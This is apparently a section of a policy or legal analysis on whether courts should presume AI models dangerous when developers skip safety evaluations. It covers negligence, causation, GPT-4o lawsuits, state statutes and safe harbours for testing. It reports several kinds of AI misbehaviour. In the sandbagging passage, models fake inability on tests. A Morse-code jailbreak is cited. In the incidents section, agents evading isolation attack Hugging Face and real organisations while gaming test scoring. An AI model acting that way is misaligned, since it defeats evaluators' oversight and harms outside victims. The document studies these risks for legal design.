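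System cards are evidence against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument, because developers publish findings in them that a claimant could use. For example, Anthropic said in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and a claimant could cite that statement in a lawsuit over a later attack.

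The cards are also selective. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed what developers had published and found that developers typically lacked comprehensive evaluations, used inconsistent methods, and rarely reported results both before and after adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Results before safeguards show what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed, and results after show how well the safeguards work. A survey of published results cannot show whether companies left out the missing ones because of legal advice, cost or haste.

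Negligence law gives developers good reason to run the customary safety tests but little reason to invent harder ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that skips an evaluation its rivals all run risks being found negligent. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard evaluations before releasing a model, and someone then gets around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. He thinks a court would probably not hold OpenAI liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

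This evidence that fear of lawsuits deters testing is weaker than Wagner's for chemicals, which was not strong. Such fear may well affect which risks a developer investigates beyond the usual ones, but it has not stopped the leading companies from testing for the best-known dangers.

### Lawsuits over a shortened test

The main lawsuits over AI testing concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The estate alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May to beat Google's Gemini by one day, which squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave).

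Other families have made similar claims. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes the case of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Her mother says Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over eighteen months and OpenAI's safety systems never intervened. In another case, the executor of a woman killed by her son claims Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that the testing had been cut short.

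In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By June there were at least eighteen, and Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it hid serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children. Eight more states sued on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. States have an advantage over families, because a state suing over deceptive marketing does not usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

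OpenAI denies that it tested too little. In its answer to the Raine complaint, it says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before launch, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Test results can therefore help a developer in court as well as hurt it.

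Even if the allegations are true, they are stronger evidence of haste than of danger. As with the untested solvents, a shortened test suggests danger only if developers cut tests short more often when they have reason to worry about the results. The families attribute the GPT-4o launch schedule to a rival's release date.

The families may not need an inference about the model, since they have the conversations. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury should be allowed to find the developer careless without further proof. This permissive inference would not depend on whether the developer had tested the model. One objection is that claimants would have less reason to uncover and publicise a company's bad decisions. He replies that they would still do so to win punitive damages, as the allegations about the GPT-4o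 launch suggest.

Causation is harder to prove, because a presumption about what a longer test would have found would not show whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI says that Raine already had a mental illness, and a jury will have to decide whether he would have lived without ChatGPT. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside one brought for his mother's estate, partly because whether the model caused his suicide is a different question from whether it caused her death.

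### What is missing in an AI misuse case

General causation, the point on which the man with kidney cancer loses, is often easy to prove in a case about an AI model. If a model wrote the program that broke into a hospital's computers, it can clearly cause that kind of harm. Claimants are more likely to have trouble with three other questions.

The first is foreseeability. A developer is normally not liable for a crime that a stranger commits with its product unless it could have foreseen that kind of misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from experts and developers make many kinds of misuse foreseeable, but they expect states to differ, as they have over gun makers' liability for shootings. In a lawsuit about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says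 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A capability evaluation could show that a model gives useful answers to people planning attacks, but only monitoring the gunman's conversations could have revealed his intentions.

The second question is whether the attacker needed the model. Suppose that 10 of 100 people with similar training could make a toxin using textbooks and a search engine, and that 13 could if they also had the model. The model accounts for 3 of the 13 successes, so there is a 23 percent chance that a successful attacker needed it. If 30 could make the toxin with the model, the chance is 67 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for the solvent, with attacks that would have succeeded anyway in place of background cases. Researchers can estimate these numbers in an uplift study, which compares volunteers who have the model with volunteers who do not, but this costs much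 more than asking a model a set of questions.

Sometimes a victim cannot even show that the attacker used a particular model. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can keep logs of what users ask. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone can run a copy privately. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer publishing the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. A presumption about what the model could do would not help a victim show whose model the attacker used.

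The last question is whether the missing test made any difference. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a claimant would have to prove that more testing would have led the developer to hold back the model or add safeguards that would have prevented the injury. Weil therefore prefers strict liability, under which the claimant would not have to identify a particular failure. Ramakrishnan thinks courts already have ways around this problem of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours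 earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay in full.

These cases help claimants less when nobody ran the test. The court in *Zuchowicz* knew that an overdose was dangerous, and the court in *Gardner* knew that a search was the sailor's only chance. A claimant who does not know what an evaluation would have found cannot yet say that skipping it made the accident more likely. A presumption could make up for that missing evidence.

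### A model released without a biology evaluation

An AI version of Wagner's rule might apply when a developer releases a model without a reasonable test for a dangerous capability and someone uses the model to cause the kind of harm the test is meant to detect. The court would then presume that the model had the capability at release and that the developer knew it did.

Suppose a company releases a model in 2027 without a biology evaluation. A year later, a former laboratory technician poisons twenty people with a toxin. The company's logs show that he asked the model hundreds of questions while making the toxin. His victims prove that he used the model, that the company ran no biology evaluation, and that such an evaluation tests for this kind of help. The court then presumes that the model could give serious help with making toxins and that the company knew.

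The company could answer by testing the model now. If it has kept a copy of the 2027 model, evaluators could put the same questions to the model in days or weeks, and so could the victims' experts if the court gave them access. In that case, the missing fact is more like the strength of a ladder than the toxicity of a solvent. A duty to keep a copy of each released version might therefore help victims as much as a presumption would.

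As with the solvent, a company that can rebut the presumption with a late test has little reason to test before release. One way to prevent this is to let a late test disprove the capability but, if the test confirms it, bar the company from arguing that it had not known. This would go only slightly beyond existing law, because American courts already treat a manufacturer as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. The late test would have to use methods that existed in 2027, since later evaluators may be able to get answers from a model that nobody could have got at the time.

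The presumption deals with foreseeability reasonably well, since a company that knew its model could help someone make a toxin can hardly say the misuse was unforeseeable. The presumption would also weaken the argument that testing would have made no difference, because a careful company that knew of the danger would have added safeguards or delayed the release. The victims would still have to argue that those safeguards would have stopped this man, who might have tried other ways of asking.

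The presumption does not establish that the attacker needed the model. If the court presumed this too, the company would pay for all 13 successful attacks in the earlier example, although its model was responsible for only 3. The company could also argue that the attacker would have used a competitor's model. If several companies sell models with the same untested ability, each could make this argument, and none would pay. A court could avoid this by asking whether the attacker would have succeeded without help from *any* model that its developer had failed to test. The companies would then be liable for their shared failure to test, but not for help the attacker could have found in a textbook.

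### Evaluations that miss what a model can do

The presumption applies only to a company that did not test, so one that tested and found nothing would escape it. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that, as researchers discovered only after its release, consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Evaluators cannot try every way of phrasing a request, and users have far more time to experiment.

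In the poisoning case, a company could have asked the model fifty biology questions in an afternoon, recorded its poor answers and called this an evaluation. A rule requiring a particular evaluation would have to specify how much time the evaluators need, what access they have to the model, and whether they test it without its safeguards. Otherwise companies would have an incentive to run the shallowest test that qualified, which was also a problem with Wagner's cheap bacterial test.

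Unlike a solvent, an AI model may be able to tell that someone is testing it. It could then perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The problem matters most for what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case, an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. The argument fails if the model can fake the inability. The paper recommends comparing the results of several methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and watching for unexpected breaks in a trend. For example, if successive versions of a model score 20, 35 and 50 percent on a hacking test, and the next version scores 30 percent although it is better at everything else, the developer should suspect that the last score understates its ability.

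It would be unfair to hold a company liable for being fooled by a method that everyone thought reliable. But a company that relied on a single suspicious score has done little more than a company with no score. If the law protects developers for testing, it should require evidence that they looked for sandbagging. Without that evidence, a clean result can be worse than none, because it protects the company and reassures its customers while the danger remains.

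### An unlimited list of tests

A solvent can hurt people in a limited number of ways, and the National Research Council could list 33 tests that covered the main ones. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice, negotiate and keep someone company, so it can do harm in as many ways as people can find to use it. After any injury, a claimant could name a test that nobody had run and that would have revealed the danger. If juries presumed the worst each time, the developer would be liable for nearly everything, however much it had tested.

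The list of capabilities to test has to exist before a model is released, as Wagner argued for chemicals. The Singapore Consensus offers a starting point, with capabilities in hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, AI research and acting without human control. A legislature or regulator would still have to turn these into specific tests and update them often, because models change quickly.

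Ramakrishnan suggests drawing the list instead from what other developers do. One of his proposals would impose extra damages after a catastrophe if the developer had not used a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and the omission was plausibly a cause of the harm. This would let the law keep up with the industry without waiting for a regulator. It could also make developers less willing to publish new tests, since each new test would raise the standard for everyone, including the company that invented it. But a company with a large safety team might welcome a standard that raises its rivals' costs.

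Any list of catastrophic capabilities would miss the harms people are suing over. The GPT-4o cases are about a model that allegedly flattered and encouraged vulnerable users. That is more a tendency than a capability, and few people in 2024 would have listed it beside biological weapons. A presumption limited to listed capabilities would not help those families. Ordinary negligence law or Ramakrishnan's inference from plainly wrong behaviour is more promising for them.

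### Harm larger than the developer

The worst harm an AI model might cause would cost more than its developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets. If it takes no precautions, its model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Total expected damage |
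|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for everyone else. A developer that must pay for any catastrophe chooses the basic programme, because it costs $60 million in all, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule does better, because a developer that takes more care may avoid liability altogether. If a court would excuse a developer with the advanced programme, that programme costs only $50 million, so the developer chooses it.

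The same should be true of a presumption that a developer can escape by testing. But on these figures, no such rule would make the developer pay for the comprehensive programme. That programme would cost $200 million even if it guaranteed complete protection from lawsuits, while staying with the basic one would cost only $60 million. A presumption can therefore lead a developer to run moderately expensive tests for catastrophic risks, but not very expensive ones unless the developer has much more to lose.

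Liability may even make matters worse after a first disaster. A developer that expects one lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan fears it might gamble on a riskier model that could earn enough to save it.

Weil's answer is to punish near misses. If a model causes a small harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. How well this works depends on how often such warnings come before catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times as large as the most a developer could pay at once, but with 10 warnings they could cover harms only 10 times as large. Courts would need good evaluations to estimate how bad the near miss could have been, and they would lack them if the developer had not tested its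 model. A presumption that the model was dangerous might be more useful here than in deciding who caused the original harm.

### Evaluations that caused harm

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had since halted its external cyber evaluations.

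In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical in which researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable for careless testing under ordinary negligence law. Hugging Face would not need a presumption about what the models could do, since the break-in showed that. Its case would depend on whether OpenAI had taken enough care to contain them.

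These incidents complicate the case for a penalty. Every test of a dangerous capability now carries some risk of doing the harm it measures, so a rule that pushes developers to test more could lead to more accidents if they test carelessly. A cyber evaluation also needs a sealed environment, and the added cost may mean that the evaluation doesn't count as affordable testing, in Wagner's sense, for a small developer.

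A pause like Anthropic's should count as a failure to test only if the company releases an untested model in the meantime. The presumption should apply in that case, because otherwise any company that had an accident could use the accident as an excuse to skip the next round of tests. If the company waits to release its next model until it can test safely, there is nothing to penalise, because nobody outside the company is using an untested model. The company should keep whatever protection it earned by testing the models it released before the pause, until it makes them significantly more capable.

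But a presumption that begins only at release leaves a gap. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, when OpenAI had not released anything to the attackers or the victim. A company can also use an untested model internally for months, to write software or do research, and the model could cause harm outside the company during that time. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability may not cover such accidents, because the company has not sold anyone a product, but that negligence law does. A presumption for AI would probably have to begin when the company first connects a model to the internet or starts using it.

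### American statutes and bills

Neither of the main American state laws on advanced AI creates a presumption against developers that fail to test or a defence for developers that have tested. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must follow their frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties if they do not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires written safety protocols against similar harms.

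SB 53 could still help a claimant indirectly. Courts often treat the violation of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. If the company in the poisoning case had promised a biology evaluation in its framework and then skipped it, the victims could argue that it had broken such a law. The company might answer that SB 53 is about transparency and does not set a standard of care toward individuals. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own promises, a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise less. A victim in the EU would have a firmer, though still uncertain, basis for the argument because the AI Act itself requires evaluations of the most capable models.

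The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. This would settle the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or, as OpenAI says of ChatGPT, a service. The bill would help the families suing over GPT-4o more than the poisoning victims, who would still have to prove that the company's failure caused their injuries.

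Rhode Island's SB 358 does contain a rebuttable presumption, but it concerns an AI system's intent. Weil, who helped design the bill, describes it in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it steals people's identities without the user's knowledge. The bill would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a human would be a legal wrong, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Some legal wrongs require intent, and many people doubt that AI systems have intentions. So if a court would infer intent from a human's behaviour, it would presume that an AI system behaving the same way had intent. The developer would be liable whether or not it had tested, so it would have a reason to run any test that might prevent such a theft. But the bill would not help people harmed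 by a user who deliberately misused a model, as the technician did.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took the opposite approach. It proposed that state-approved private organisations would certify AI models, and that certification would help developers defend themselves against injury claims. The value of this safe harbour to the public would depend almost entirely on how hard the certificate was to get.

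### Privileges and safe harbours for evaluations

The argument for a privilege starts from the fear that Ramakrishnan describes. If claimants could never use an evaluation in court, a developer could investigate the risks that worry it most without creating evidence against itself. The Singapore Consensus warns that methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share, which is another reason, unrelated to lawsuits, to keep some evaluations secret. But this secrecy does not require a privilege, because a court can let the claimant's lawyers and experts read an evaluation without publishing it, as courts do with trade secrets.

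A privilege would hurt claimants less in an AI case than it would hurt the man with kidney cancer, because their experts could test the model again. But the experts could not recreate the evidence of what the company knew when it released the model. Without that evidence, the victims of the poisoning could show that the model was dangerous but not that the company knew of the danger and released it anyway. They would lose their best argument for punitive damages, and the company would lose its strongest reason to act on a bad test result. This situation closely resembles the numerical example of a firm that tests in secret and sells the hazardous product anyway.

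*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues instead that the law should require developers to document their risk management in a form that courts and the public can examine. A developer that must record its findings, and knows that a jury may read them, has good reason to fix any problem first. Without such a duty, the paper argues, developers have an incentive to suppress evidence of danger. The duty would address both halves of Wagner's problem, but only if the law specified what developers must investigate. If a company had to document only the evaluations it chose to run, it could run fewer.

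Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a compromise in which legislatures would require developers to investigate and document risks, and could let this count as evidence that the developer was not negligent. Claimants would still have access to the documents. This modest reward for testing seems right, as long as it depends on how the developer responded to what it found. A company that found its model could help someone poison people and released it unchanged should not be able to use its testing as a defence.

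Others want full protection for developers that meet a standard. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes a compromise in which the industry or a standards body would write best practices for security and reducing risk, and a company that followed them would have an effective safe harbour. A company that ignored them could still sell its model but would face ordinary liability. He thinks this would leave room for a start-up with a better idea. In the long term, he would prefer that AI companies and their customers agree by contract on who pays for which harms. That system would do little for the poisoning victims, who had no contract with anyone, and he concedes that it probably would not cover catastrophic risks.

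Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of safe harbours because a protected company has no reason to do more than the standard requires. Safety practices could then stop improving while researchers still know little about what works. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also criticises blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. It calls this a cruder substitute for liability insurance, since an insurer can raise its price when a developer takes more risks. The paper prefers making it easy for companies to report incidents anonymously to a government database, much as American hospitals report errors to patient safety organisations.

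These objections are strongest against a safe harbour that covers every claim. A narrower one could protect a developer only from the presumption, so that a company that had run and published the required evaluations would face ordinary negligence law. The company would have a reason to run the tests and would remain liable if it ignored the results. It would gain less than under a full safe harbour, but would have little ground to object, since it already faces ordinary negligence law.

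Someone would also have to judge whether the evaluations were good enough. Ramakrishnan would impose extra damages if a developer that had wrongfully injured someone had not employed competent and credibly independent evaluators, and would make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. These penalties would apply only after a claimant had won, so they would increase liability without making it easier for a victim to prove a case. Independent evaluators may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models, that some of these people may still hold shares in those companies, and that the organisations all need the companies' permission to get access.

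In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service, which exist to prevent misuse, also discourage honest safety research, because some outside researchers fear that the company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. They asked the major developers to promise not to do this to people who test in good faith. Their safe harbour would not keep any results from claimants, and it would produce evaluations that the developer had not chosen. It could also supply the evidence of foreseeability that misuse victims often lack. If a researcher had tested the model's biology skills in 2027 and emailed the company her findings, the company could not later say that nobody had warned it.
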